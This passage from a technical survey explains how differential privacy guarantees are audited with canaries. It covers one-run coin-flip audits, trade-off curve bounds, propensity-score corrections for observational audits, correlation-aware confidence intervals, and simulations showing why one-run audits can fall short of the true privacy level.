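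The term contains m, the number of canaries, and not r, the number of guesses. An auditor who abstains on most canaries therefore still pays for them. Steinke and colleagues show why with a deliberately awkward algorithm. It picks r canaries at random and publishes a guess for each. In most runs, every guess is correct with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). With probability β, however, the accuracy of all r guesses rises together to

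a + (1 − a) · p, where a = mδ/(rβ).

This algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy because δ is exactly the product of the probability r/m that a given canary is among the r, the probability β that the run is of the more accurate kind, and the extra chance a of revealing the coin. When β is 0.05, the more accurate runs occur 5% of the time, so an auditor who wants 95% confidence has to consider them.

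For m = 100,000, r = 1,500, δ = 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.05, a is 1/75, or about 0.013. The factor multiplying δ is more than 1,300, and Steinke and colleagues call δ's contribution non-negligible, but it has little effect on the count at these settings. In an accurate run, the algorithm reveals about 20 of the 1,500 coins outright, but at ε = 3 about 19 of those guesses would have been right anyway. The effect is much larger when r is small. With only 20 guesses from the same 100,000 canaries, a equals 1, and all 20 guesses are correct in 5% of runs even if ε is 0. An auditor who ignored δ would wrongly conclude from such a run that ε ≥ 1.8.

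At r = 1,500, the theorem's correction for δ seems larger than this algorithm justifies. Rejecting ε = 3 at 95% confidence takes 1,443 correct guesses when δ is 0 and about 1,456 when δ is 10⁻⁵, yet the algorithm gains only one correct guess on average in its accurate runs. Steinke and colleagues see little room to improve the theorem, but their example does not establish that the full correction is necessary at these settings. Some of the correction may arise because the proof adds the extra guesses to a full set of r ordinary ones.

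Dependence between canaries matters again once δ is positive, because all the guesses can become more accurate together. Steinke and colleagues do not expect real algorithms to behave this way, but they know of no general method for ruling it out. A much smaller δ would shrink the correction, but the ε proved with a privacy accountant grows as δ falls.

### Using the whole trade-off curve

Part of the difficulty is that two numbers describe a real algorithm poorly. For each false-positive rate that an attacker accepts, there is a highest true-positive rate that the attacker can reach, and these pairs form the algorithm's trade-off curve. Let g(x) be the highest TPR at an FPR of x. A guarantee of this form, known as f-differential privacy, requires

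P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ g(P[M(D′) ∈ S])

for all neighbouring datasets and all sets of outcomes. An (ε, δ) guarantee is the special case in which g is the straight line e^ε · x + δ. For Gaussian noise, the true curve bends and touches such a line at only one point. A proof that applies the line to events of many different probabilities is therefore loose for almost all of them.

Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run*, keep the coin-flip procedure and replace the line with the curve. Let p_k be the probability of exactly k correct guesses. For any set K of counts between 1 and r, they prove that

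Σ k · p_k / m ≤ g(Σ (r − k + 1) · p_(k−1) / m),

with both sums over the values of k in K.

The inequality follows from changing one coin. Suppose we pick a canary at random. The left side is the probability that the guess on it is correct and the total number of correct guesses is in K. If we reverse that canary's coin and keep everything else fixed, including the guesses, the correct guess becomes wrong and the total drops from k to k − 1. The sum inside g is the probability that the guess is wrong and the total is k − 1 for some k in K. The datasets before and after the reversal are neighbours, so the curve bounds the first probability in terms of the second. Because g is concave, the inequality still holds after averaging over the canaries and the other coins.

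For pure ε-privacy, g(x) = e^ε · x, and taking a single k gives

p_k / p_(k−1) ≤ e^ε · (r − k + 1) / k.

The right side equals the ratio of successive probabilities in the binomial distribution of Steinke and colleagues, so the new inequality includes their result as a special case. For other curves, it replaces the binomial with a bound suited to the algorithm. It requires neither the scores nor the guesses to be independent.

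To test a claimed curve, the auditor assumes that the probability of a count at least as high as the observed count c is more than 5%. The inequality then gives a minimum probability for counts of c − 1 or more, then for c − 2 or more, and so on down to zero. If the accumulated probability exceeds 1, the assumption cannot hold, and the auditor rejects the claim. The bound has no separate mδ term, so adding canaries does not make it worse. On simulated Gaussian noise with a true ε of 4.37, the lower bound rises from 2.61 to 3.61.

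Mahloujifar and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit from the older theorem by testing many (ε, δ) points along the curve with one set of guesses. This brought the bound to only 2.71 in the same simulation. Each test still describes the algorithm with a single straight line, so combining the results does not recover the information in the curve's bend.

Auditors who use the curve method can overstate ε when they convert the result to a single value. They usually choose a family of curves in advance, such as those of Gaussian noise at various strengths, and report the ε of the most private curve that they cannot reject from the guesses. That figure is a lower bound only if the family suits the algorithm. Randomised response with ε = 1 allows 73% correct guesses. The Gaussian curve that allows the same accuracy without abstentions has an ε of about 5.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With enough guesses,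 an auditor who assumed Gaussian curves would report nearly 5.6 for an algorithm whose true ε is 1. The auditor would be right to reject each Gaussian curve, since randomised response violates it, but the conversion to ε would be wrong.

This limits what the method can show about faulty code. If the auditor rejects the curve that a developer's privacy accountant computed, the code violates that curve. But the rejection alone doesn't establish the code's true ε, which also depends on whether the fault changed the curve's shape.

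Later work tries to narrow the remaining gap. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, also start from trade-off curves and report tight results for several private algorithms. As *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points out, an audit by any of these methods can be valid even if its lower bounds do not approach the true ε as the amount of data grows. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, found that neither the curves nor the older theorem was clearly better when the auditor sees only the final model.

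### What the auditor still has to ensure

The proofs replace an assumption about the model with conditions on the experiment. The auditor must use an independent coin flip to decide whether to include each canary. Independence is easy to break by accident. Liu and colleagues keep the training set's size fixed by including exactly half the canaries. Someone who knows all the other assignments can work out the last one without looking at the model, so the conditional probability in the proof can reach 1 whatever ε is. The effect is probably small with thousands of canaries, but the theorem as stated does not cover this design. The paired design also keeps the size fixed but avoids this problem.

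The coins must also be independent of the canaries' design, and information about the coins may reach the guesses only through the output of training. If an auditor mislabels some canaries and gives those a higher chance of inclusion, the label alone carries information about membership, and an attack that uses it will succeed even if the model leaks nothing. The same problem arises if whoever makes the guesses has seen the list of included canaries.

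Finally, the auditor should fix the number of guesses, r, beforehand. At δ = 0, the proof conditions on all the guesses, so the auditor may choose r after seeing the scores, as long as the choice does not use the coins. When δ is positive, the theorem above requires a limit on r that holds in every run. Steinke and colleagues give a variant that allows r to depend on the scores but needs a larger correction. If the auditor requires τ more correct guesses than the binomial limit, the error probability increases by at most 2mδ/τ. With 5,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, requiring ten extra correct guesses keeps that increase to at most 0.01.

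Neither version covers an auditor who tries several values of r, compares each set of guesses with the coins and reports the highest lower bound. Each additional value is another opportunity for a high count to occur by chance. Several published audits, including those of Steinke and colleagues, use a value of r chosen this way.

### Audits in which nobody tossed the coins

Outsiders auditing a finished model cannot randomise its training data. They may know some examples that were in the training set and some that were not, and could count correct guesses on these instead. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) compares the coin-flip procedure to a randomised medical trial, and counting guesses on known examples to an observational study, in which the treated and untreated groups may have differed from the start.

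An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same output has an ε of 0. But if the known members are books published before 2020 and the known non-members are books published after 2023, an attacker can tell them apart by vocabulary or topic. If the attacker gets 950 out of 1,000 guesses right this way, the formula for fair coins would give ε ≥ 2.7, even though the algorithm leaks nothing.

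The error enters the proof at Bayes' rule, where the prior probability of membership is no longer ½. Let π(x) be the probability that an example with features x is a member, judged from the features alone. Statisticians call this the propensity score. The log-odds of membership after seeing the model's output are then

log(π(x) / (1 − π(x))) + log(A / B),

where A and B are again the probabilities of the output with the example in and out. Privacy limits only the second term, to at most ε in either direction. An auditor who attributes the whole sum to the model counts differences between the two groups as leakage.

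Cebere and colleagues offer two corrections. The simpler one subtracts the largest possible contribution of the features from the measured lower bound. If every propensity score lies between 0.2 and 0.8, that contribution is log 4 ≈ 1.39, so a measured lower bound of 3.0 would leave about 1.6 for the model. This subtracts more than necessary when most scores are close to ½, because it applies the correction for the most recognisable example to every example.

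The other correction treats examples individually. Write s for the absolute value of log(π/(1 − π)). The auditor keeps each correct guess only with probability

(1 + e^(−ε−s)) / (1 + e^(−ε)),

and counts the discarded ones as wrong. For ε = 1 and a propensity of 0.8, a guess may be right up to 91.6% of the time, and keeping 80% of the correct guesses brings this down to 73.1%. That is the limit for ε = 1 with fair coins, so the auditor can again compare the count with a binomial distribution, apart from the term for δ. Where π is ½, the auditor keeps every guess.

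Both corrections need some overlap between the features of members and non-members. If the features reveal membership completely, no audit can isolate the model's contribution. Cebere and colleagues illustrate this with emails from the company Enron, which were in the training data of the Pythia language models, and a collection of spam emails meant to serve as non-members. Classifiers that never used the audited model separated the two collections almost perfectly, and the corrected lower bound was zero.

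The auditor also has to estimate the propensity scores, usually with a classifier trained on separate examples. The audit remains valid if the estimates overstate how recognisable the examples are, but it can produce a false lower bound if they understate it. Cebere and colleagues repeat the estimation on 600 resampled datasets and report a low quantile of the resulting bounds. This quantile has the claimed confidence only approximately, for large samples and under conditions that the auditor cannot check. A critic can refute a set of propensity scores by finding features that predict membership better than the scores allow.

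Their experiments suggest that the correction is large. They express leakage as μ, the distance between the means of two unit-variance Gaussians that are as hard to tell apart as the outputs on neighbouring datasets. In a simulation with a true μ of 2/3, the uncorrected bound rose above the true value as the groups became more different, while the corrected bounds stayed below it. They also fine-tuned GPT-2-small on Wikipedia text, using machine-written passages as non-members. After 150 passes through the data, the uncorrected bound was 1.86, and the corrected bound was between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on how they estimated the propensity scores. The true μ is unknown in that experiment, so only the simulation tests validity directly.

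An observational audit also reintroduces an independence assumption. Cebere and colleagues require each example, together with its membership, to be an independent draw. Emails from one thread and consecutive frames from a wildlife camera break this condition. If near-identical frames fall on both sides of the split, the non-members resemble training data, and the audit may find little leakage in a model that has memorised its images. When fair coin flips decide membership, such near-duplicates can also make members harder to detect, but they cannot invalidate the lower bound.

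## Confidence intervals that measure the correlation between canaries

Counting correct guesses works with one run because the auditor never has to estimate the average TPR and FPR. Pillutla and colleagues, working independently of Steinke and colleagues in 2023, do estimate these rates. They train several models, measure how strongly the test results for different canaries are correlated across the models, and use that correlation to set the width of the confidence interval. Their design draws the canaries at random, so they first extend differential privacy to random datasets.

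### Random datasets and random tests

Ordinary differential privacy concerns two fixed neighbouring datasets and a fixed set of outcomes. Lifted differential privacy lets all three be random. Suppose an auditor draws two datasets D₀ and D₁ and a set of outcomes R from a joint distribution under which D₀ and D₁ are always neighbours. An algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-lifted differential privacy if

P[M(D₁) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D₀) ∈ R] + δ

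for every such distribution that is independent of M's own randomness. The probabilities now cover the auditor's draws as well as the noise in training. In an audit, R contains the models that lead to the verdict "present" for a particular canary. It is random because the canary is.

The lifted definition is equivalent to the ordinary one. A fixed choice of datasets and outcomes is a special case of a random one, so lifted privacy implies ordinary privacy. Conversely, if M satisfies the ordinary definition, the inequality holds for each triple (D₀, D₁, R) that the auditor might draw. Averaging both sides over the draws preserves the inequality and leaves the constant δ unchanged. A violation of the lifted inequality is therefore a violation of ordinary differential privacy. Pillutla and colleagues credit earlier work on a definition called Pufferfish privacy with a special case of this result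 for δ = 0.

The proof fails if the auditor's draws depend on the noise. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and publishes a random real number leaks nothing. But if the auditor looks at the number published for D₁ and then defines R as the set containing only that number, the probability is 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The auditor must therefore fix the rule for choosing R before seeing the models. Pillutla and colleagues learn the threshold of their test from separate samples.

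Random canaries let the auditor run many tests on each model, but they do not make the attack stronger. Suppose the auditor picks one of two canaries with equal probability. The test detects the first with a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 1%, which implies ε ≥ 3.7, but cannot detect the second, for which both rates are 1%. The average rates are 20.5% and 1%, so the lower bound drops to 3.0. Averaging can never give a higher lower bound than the best canary in the distribution would give alone.

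### K canaries against K − 1

Let D be the ordinary training set, and let D₁ be D with K canaries added, all drawn independently from one distribution. Removing canary k from D₁ leaves a dataset that differs from D₁ in one example, so the ordinary ε and δ apply however large K is. Comparing D₁ with D would require group privacy, which multiplies ε by K.

With a fixed list of canaries, this leave-one-out design would require a separate model for each false-positive test. To find out how often the test wrongly reports canary 1, the auditor needs a model trained with all the canaries except canary 1, so a hundred tests, each for a different canary, would take a hundred models.

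Random canaries remove this cost. A left-out canary is a random draw that had no influence on the model, and the same is true of a fresh canary that the auditor draws and never adds to any dataset. If the test for a canary depends only on that canary and the model, both have the same probability of a false positive. The auditor can therefore train one model with K − 1 canaries and test it for as many fresh ones as desired. In each of n rounds, the auditor

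1. draws K + m canaries from the chosen distribution;
2. trains one model on D plus the first K canaries, and another on D plus the first K − 1;
3. tests the first model for its K canaries, which gives K verdicts for the TPR;
4. tests the second model for the m fresh canaries, which gives m verdicts for the FPR.

After n rounds and 2n trained models, the auditor computes a lower confidence limit for the TPR and an upper one for the FPR and puts them into the usual formula, ε ≥ log((TPR − δ)/FPR).

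Raising K adds canaries to the training set, where they can interfere with one another and lower the TPR. Pillutla and colleagues point out that raising m introduces no such bias, because fresh canaries never enter training.

An auditor who defines neighbouring datasets by replacement can train half as many models. Both datasets then contain K canaries, so the auditor can test the same model for the canaries it was trained on and for fresh ones. The resulting lower bound is on ε under the replacement definition.

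Each test must depend only on its own canary. The auditor therefore cannot rank the canaries and report the top 10% as present, because the verdict on one would depend on the scores of the rest. The threshold can still adapt to the run. For example, the auditor can set aside a fixed list of reference examples and report a canary as present if its loss is below the fifth percentile of the losses on that list.

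Drawing canaries independently from a small pool also causes a problem, because it can produce duplicates. With 100 possible canaries and K = 16, a fresh canary has a 14% chance of being identical to one of the 15 in the training set. The test will tend to classify such a duplicate as present, which raises the FPR. The lower bound remains valid, but it can hardly exceed 2 even if the test detects every canary in the training set. Drawing all K + m canaries without replacement avoids the duplicates. The argument still works, because a left-out canary and a fresh one have the same relationship to the K − 1 canaries in the training set.

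### The variance of the average verdict

Let x_k be 1 if the test reports canary k as present in the model trained on all K canaries, and 0 otherwise. Because the auditor draws and treats all the canaries the same way, the results x₁, …, x_K are exchangeable: renumbering the canaries does not change their joint distribution. Exchangeable results need not be independent. For example, if the test reported every canary as present in half of the runs and none in the other half, the results would be exchangeable but perfectly correlated.

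Exchangeability means that every canary has the same probability of a positive verdict, μ₁, and every pair has the same probability of two positive verdicts, μ₂. If the verdicts were independent, μ₂ would equal μ₁². The difference μ₂ − μ₁² is the covariance between any two verdicts, and it is the only feature of the verdicts' dependence that affects the variance of their average.

Let A = (x₁ + … + x_K)/K be the proportion of positive verdicts in one run. Squaring the sum gives K terms of the form x_k², which equal x_k because a verdict is 0 or 1, and K(K − 1) products of two different verdicts. Hence

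E[A²] = [Kμ₁ + K(K − 1)μ₂] / K²,

and subtracting μ₁² gives

Var(A) = (μ₁ − μ₂)/K + (μ₂ − μ₁²).

This is the earlier variance formula for correlated canaries, written in terms of quantities the auditor can estimate. Only the first term shrinks as K grows.

If K = 100, μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 0.26, the first term is 0.24/100 = 0.0024 and the second is 0.26 − 0.25 = 0.01, so the variance is 0.0124. It would be 0.0025 if the verdicts were independent, and 0.25 with a single canary. The 100 canaries therefore give about the same variance as 20 independent ones. A correlation of only 0.04 between two verdicts accounts for about four fifths of the variance. Even with unlimited canaries, the variance could not fall below 0.01, the same as with 25 independent canaries.

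The auditor can estimate μ₂ without running more tests. If the test reports s of the K canaries in a run, then the two canaries are both reported in s(s − 1) of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs, and the auditor averages this fraction over the n runs. The paper's appendix defines μ₂ correctly, but the formula in the main text is too small by a factor of two. Using that formula in the example above would make the covariance negative and the interval far too narrow.

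### From the variance to an interval

Pillutla and colleagues build their intervals on Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent quantities between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. Here the independent quantities are the proportions A from the n runs. With probability at least 1 − β, their average differs from μ₁ by at most

√(2 · log(2/β) · Var(A) / n) + 2 · log(2/β) / (3n).

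An auditor who knows nothing about the correlation has to assume the worst case, that all the verdicts in a run are identical. The variance is then μ₁(1 − μ₁), the same as for one canary, and the interval has width of order 1/√n. Pillutla and colleagues call this the first-order interval. To get the second-order interval, the auditor computes an upper confidence limit for μ₂ from the same runs, puts it into the variance formula, and splits the permitted error probability between that limit and the final interval. If the verdicts are nearly independent, the leading term of the width falls to order 1/√(nK), as if every canary had its own run.

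Because the auditor doesn't know μ₂, the variance is calculated from its upper limit, which exceeds the estimate by an amount of order 1/√n. After division by n and a square root, this excess adds a term of order 1/n^(3/4) to the interval's width. Adding canaries does not reduce this term. If the covariance shrinks in proportion to 1/K, as it roughly does in simulations with Gaussian noise, the other terms fall to this size at about K = √n. This is why Pillutla and colleagues recommend about 32 canaries for 1,000 runs.

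This penalty is large at realistic numbers of runs. The table continues the example with 100 canaries, a measured μ₁ of 0.5 and a measured μ₂ of 0.26. It gives the lower limit on the TPR at 97.5% confidence, calculated from the published algorithms.

| Method | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 canaries, assuming independence | 0.497 | 0.499 |
| 100 canaries, second-order Wilson | 0.482 | 0.496 |
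| 100 canaries, second-order Bernstein | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| One canary, Clopper-Pearson | 0.469 | 0.490 |

The Wilson interval, which Pillutla and colleagues use in their experiments, replaces Bernstein's inequality with a normal approximation. It is narrower, but its stated confidence is exact only in the limit of many runs. The Bernstein interval is valid for any number of runs, but with 1,000 runs it gives no improvement here over planting a single canary. Most of the loss comes from uncertainty about μ₂, not from the correlation itself. If the measured covariance had been exactly zero, the Wilson limit would have risen only from 0.482 to 0.484.

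Higher-order intervals reduce this uncertainty by applying the same idea again. The upper limit for μ₂ is loose because it allows for the worst-case variance between runs in the proportion of positive pairs. That variance depends on μ₃ and μ₄, the probabilities that three and four given canaries all test positive. Estimating these gives the fourth-order interval, whose width can shrink as fast as 1/n^(7/8) with about n^(3/4) canaries. In general, the width of an interval of order ℓ, where ℓ is a power of two, can shrink as fast as 1/n^((2ℓ−1)/(2ℓ)), provided that the corresponding higher-order covariances shrink in proportion to 1/K. Each stage divides the permitted error probability further, and Pillutla and colleagues found little benefit beyond the second order.

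Pillutla and colleagues advise auditors to design "orthogonal" canaries, so that training on one hardly changes whether the test detects another. Random gradient vectors in a high-dimensional model come close to this. If the canaries turn out to be correlated, the interval is less precise but still valid, because its width depends on the measured covariance.

### Why one run is not enough

With a single run, the estimate of the covariance carries no information about the true one. If the test reports a proportion a of the K canaries, the estimates are μ̂₁ = a and μ̂₂ = a(Ka − 1)/(K − 1), and therefore

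μ̂₂ − μ̂₁² = −a(1 − a)/(K − 1).

This is never positive, whatever the true correlation. Putting both estimates into the variance formula gives exactly zero, since one observation has no spread. An auditor who relied on these estimates would conclude that the measured rate was perfectly accurate. The Bernstein interval avoids that mistake because, with n = 1 and the confidence level used above, its last term alone is about 2.9, so the interval covers every possible rate from 0 to 1.

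Resampling the canaries does not measure their correlation either. One method in *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software framework for privacy audits, computes its interval by repeatedly sampling from the canary set, and it assumes that the canaries give independent results. Resampling measures how much the verdicts vary between canaries within one model. A disturbance that affected all the canaries is present in every resample, so it adds nothing to the measured spread. An auditor who estimates error rates from one run therefore has to assume something about the correlation. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, models canary scores as independent Gaussian draws.

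A shortage of runs also limits multi-run audits when false positives are rare. A fault that made every fresh canary look present in one run in 500 would add 0.2 percentage points to the FPR. It would have a 13% chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs, and then testing a million fresh canaries on each model would not reveal it. An interval that is valid under any correlation must allow for such faults. After 1,000 runs without a false positive, its upper limit on the FPR therefore cannot be below 0.37%, the same as for one canary per run. The ceiling of 5.6 on the lower bound for ε, calculated earlier for a perfect attack on 1,000 models per side, still applies.

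The method helps more when both error rates are well above zero. With a measured FPR of 1% over 1,000 runs, 100 fresh canaries per run and a correlation of 0.04, the second-order Wilson upper limit is about 1.5%, compared with 1.8% for one canary. This raises the lower bound on ε by less than 0.2. For DP-SGD models, Pillutla and colleagues report that the method reduces the number of training runs by a factor of two to three on average, much less than the hundredfold reduction that motivated the shortcut.

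### Measured correlation or counted guesses

Neither this method nor the guess-counting theorem assumes that canaries in the same run are independent, but they rely on different sources of randomness. The guess-counting theorem, from Steinke and colleagues, requires an independent coin flip for each canary and lets the canaries differ in any way. Because Pillutla and colleagues' method requires independently trained models, as well as canaries drawn from the same distribution, an auditor who can train only one model has to use the guess-counting theorem.

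Pillutla and colleagues describe the confidence intervals of the guess-counting method as "non-adaptive and worst-case", in contrast to their own. This is accurate but can mislead, because at δ = 0 the worst-case interval is the same binomial interval that independence would justify. It therefore includes no allowance for correlation that measuring the correlation could remove. Pillutla and colleagues also object that Steinke and colleagues use only the accuracy of the guesses and not the TPR and FPR separately. Letting the auditor abstain largely resolves this objection, since the odds that a guess of "in" is correct equal TPR/FPR.

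The worst-case approach has other drawbacks. With Gaussian noise, the count of correct guesses usually implies an ε below the true one, even with unlimited canaries. With estimated rates, the confidence limits converge to the true TPR and FPR as n grows, and the lower bound approaches the true ε if the threshold is good and the canaries do not interfere with each other. The correction for δ in the guess-counting theorem also grows with the number of canaries, whereas Pillutla and colleagues subtract δ from the TPR once, regardless of the number of canaries.

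These advantages matter most when each run takes little compute, for instance when the algorithm publishes a noisy sum and an auditor can repeat it 100,000 times. For a large network, an auditor may only be able to do five or ten runs, too few for a useful estimate of μ₂. The auditor could instead toss new coins in each run and add up the correct guesses from all the runs. At δ = 0 the binomial limit still holds for the total, because the limit on each guess applies whatever happened in earlier runs.

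## Simulations with a known privacy level: correlation, interference and lost tightness

When an audit of a neural network returns a lower bound well below the proved ε, the cause could be a pessimistic proof, a weak attack or the audit's statistics. For simple algorithms, a formula gives the true ε, so researchers can measure how far an audit falls short and work out why.

### A noisy sum of random vectors

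Pillutla and colleagues simulated an algorithm that sums unit vectors in d dimensions and publishes the result with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. Each canary is a unit vector in a random direction. The auditor sees only the published sums and judges a canary present if its dot product with the sum exceeds a threshold. The confidence limits come from the intervals that measure the correlation between canaries.

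This method certified a lower bound of 0.85 with 4,096 trials, compared with 65,536 for a single canary. It certified a lower bound of 0.67 with 1,024 trials, compared with 4,096. These 16-fold and 4-fold savings are much smaller than the number of canaries per run, which would be 64 and 32 under the recommended rule of K = √n.

A short calculation shows what the extra canaries do. The score of a canary in the sum has three parts: its dot product with itself, which is 1, its dot products with the K − 1 other canaries, and the noise. Two random unit vectors have a dot product with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so

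Var(score) = σ² + (K − 1)/d.

The score of a fresh canary that is not in the sum has the same variance but a mean of 0. The other canaries therefore act as extra noise, which is the simplest form of interference. When σ = 2, the true ε is about 2.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With 256 canaries in 100 dimensions, the variance rises from 4 to 6.55, and the score separates present from absent canaries only as well as it would for a single canary under an algorithm with ε ≈ 1.5. In 10,000 dimensions, the same 256 canaries make almost no difference.

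The overlap between two canaries also correlates their scores, because their dot product with each other appears in both. The correlation between the scores of two canaries in the sum is

ρ = 1 / (dσ² + K − 1).

Pillutla and colleagues found that the measured covariance between verdicts fell approximately as 1/d, as expected from this formula. It also fell approximately as 1/K, which is harder to interpret because, by the formula, adding canaries lowers the correlation noticeably only when K is comparable to dσ². Sampling error could explain some of the measured decline. Even if all the verdicts were independent, the covariance measured over n runs would typically differ from zero by an amount proportional to 1/(K√n). The measurements are therefore weak evidence that extra canaries reduce the true correlation. The confidence interval narrows whether or not they do, since its width depends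 on the measured covariance.

Correlation does little harm in this simulation. With the value of ρ above, the factor 1 + (K − 1)ρ in the variance of the average score is at most 2, so the average over K canaries is at least as precise as an average over K/2 independent ones. Interference is the more serious limit because it weakens every test.

### Choosing the number of canaries

Pillutla and colleagues computed each lower bound with both a first-order and a second-order confidence interval, to separate the effect of interference from the gain in precision. Extra canaries do not narrow the first-order interval, so any fall in its lower bound as K grows must come from interference. The gain in precision is the difference between the first-order and second-order lower bounds at the same K.

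The loss from interference grew steadily with the number of canaries, K, while the gain in precision levelled off. The lower bound therefore rose with K and then fell, and any K between 32 and 256 worked well. More dimensions improved the result by reducing both interference and correlation.

### Loose bounds from independent canaries

A one-run audit can give a lower bound well below the true ε even when the canaries do not affect one another. Steinke and colleagues showed this with two idealised algorithms that treat each canary separately. With randomised response, 10,000 guesses give a lower bound of 3.87, which is below the true ε of 4 only because of sampling error.

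The other algorithm represents each coin as +1 or −1 and publishes it with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2. Its true ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With 100,000 canaries, the best lower bound was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. The shortfall of 1.7 has several parts:

| Stage | ε |
|---|---:|
| True value at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 4.38 |
| Log-odds of a correct guess, 1,439 out of 1,510 | 3.01 |
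| After allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence | 2.81 |
| After the theorem's correction for δ | 2.675 |

Most of the loss occurs before any statistical correction, because few published values reveal as much as ε allows. A value of y gives log-odds of y/2 that the coin was +1. Log-odds of 4.38 therefore require a value of 8.76, almost four standard deviations above the mean for an included canary. Of about 50,000 included canaries, only two or three will score that high. To make 755 guesses of "in", the auditor has to accept values down to about 5.4, where the log-odds are only 2.7.

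Making fewer guesses does not solve the problem. If the auditor guessed on only the 100 most extreme values, about 98 guesses would be right and the log-odds would be 3.8, but this result would certify an ε of only 2.7, even with no correction for δ. Randomised response avoids this trade-off because every report carries the same amount of evidence.

Steinke and colleagues attribute the gap to their theorem having to cover contrived algorithms as well as realistic ones, which makes the lower bound too sensitive to δ. They note that the Gaussian algorithm does satisfy ε = 2.675, but only with a δ of 0.0039, which is 393 times the δ in the audit. The explicit correction for δ contributes little to the gap, since without it the lower bound would still be only about 2.9, using the best choice of about 500 guesses. The larger problem is that the theorem compares the auditor's accuracy with that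 of randomised response. The trade-off-curve method of Mahloujifar and colleagues compares it with the Gaussian curve instead, which recovers much of the lost tightness.

### Three reasons why one run can miss a leak

In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett asked how much of this shortfall a better auditor could avoid. They assume the best possible canaries and guesses and set δ to 0. They call an audit asymptotically tight if its lower bounds approach the true ε as the number of guesses grows. This requires the proportion of correct guesses to approach e^ε/(e^ε + 1). A multi-run audit can be asymptotically tight for every algorithm, but for some algorithms a one-run audit cannot. They give three algorithms with infinite ε that look almost or completely private in a one-run audit.

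The algorithm Name and Shame picks one training example at random and publishes it. The auditor can be certain about that example but learns nothing about the others, so accuracy approaches 50% as the number of guesses grows. The one certain guess provides almost no statistical evidence, since a random guess would be right half the time. A one-run audit therefore needs many exposed canaries, even though differential privacy protects even the most exposed person.

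The All or Nothing mechanism publishes the entire dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The best possible accuracy is ½ + p/2 on average, or 50.5% for p = 1%. With that p, the auditor has no information in 99% of runs, however many canaries there are. Any method that uses only a few runs has the same problem.

The third algorithm shows interference at its most extreme. It publishes the exclusive-or (XOR) of the coins, a bit that shows whether the number of heads is odd or even. Differential privacy protects against an attacker who knows all the other data, and such an attacker could use this bit to work out the one remaining coin. The auditor of a single run flips the coins at random and guesses without knowing any of them, so with two or more canaries the bit reveals nothing about any particular coin.

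Averaging is another common source of interference. Suppose an algorithm publishes the exact number of heads among n coins. Keinan and colleagues prove that the auditor's accuracy is at most ½ + 1/(2√n), which is 50.5% for 10,000 coins. Abstaining does not help, because the count gives the same evidence about every coin. But an attacker who knew the other 9,999 coins could work out the last one with certainty.

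### Which algorithms a one-run audit can measure tightly

To turn these examples into a general result, Keinan and colleagues define the evidence that an output o gives about canary i, for an auditor who does not know the other coins:

ℓ_i(o) = log( P[o | canary i in] / P[o | canary i out] ).

Both probabilities average over the other coins. The best guess about canary i is then right with probability e^|ℓ_i|/(e^|ℓ_i| + 1). An auditor who must make k guesses does best by guessing the k canaries with the largest |ℓ_i|, and the expected accuracy is the average of this probability over those k canaries.

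That accuracy falls short of e^ε/(e^ε + 1) for the reasons in the three examples. The average over k canaries cannot exceed the value for the most exposed canary, and the average over outputs cannot exceed the value for the most revealing output. An attacker who doesn't know the other coins has to average over them, which can only weaken the evidence compared with knowing them.

A one-run audit is asymptotically tight if and only if, for every ε′ below the true ε, the number of canaries with |ℓ_i| ≥ ε′ grows without limit as the auditor adds canaries. These canaries can be a tiny fraction of the total, because the auditor can abstain on the rest. If the auditor had to guess on every canary, nearly all would need |ℓ_i| ≥ ε′, as in randomised response.

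Algorithms that process each example separately meet the condition. One such algorithm adds independent Laplace noise to coins represented as +1 and −1. At ε = 4, guessing every coin is 93.2% accurate, which implies an ε of only 2.6. But any published value above 1 or below −1, as about half of them are, gives log-odds of exactly 4. An auditor who guesses only on those values reaches 98.2%, the highest accuracy that ε = 4 allows. With Gaussian noise, the log-odds keep growing with the published value, so ε is infinite at δ = 0 and the theorem does not determine how tight an audit can be at δ = 10⁻⁵.

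DP-SGD lies between these cases. Summing gradients causes interference, but the sum is separate in each coordinate, so canaries that use different coordinates need not interfere. Keinan and colleagues model this by dividing n coins into sets of size s and publishing the exact number of heads in each set. The count reveals every coin in a set if they all match, which happens with probability 2^−(s−1). The audit is asymptotically tight if s grows more slowly than log n, because the number of fully revealed sets then keeps increasing. They state in their appendix that this condition is also necessary, but that is too strict. With sets of size ½ log₂ n, the expected number of fully revealed sets is still about 4√n/log₂ n, which grows without limit.

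This suggests that auditors can benefit from putting several canaries in each coordinate and accepting some interference. Keinan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates, 100 steps and a true ε of 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They used Dirac canaries, each confined to one coordinate, and no other training data. In each audit, the auditor saw every step and made 100 guesses. The average lower bound on ε was 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight, because the most extreme scores among 8,000 canaries are more revealing than those among 1,000. Beyond a certain number of canaries per coordinate, interference outweighed this benefit. Even the better result was less than a third of the true ε, although the auditor had far more access than most real audits allow.

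### Revealing the coins one at a time

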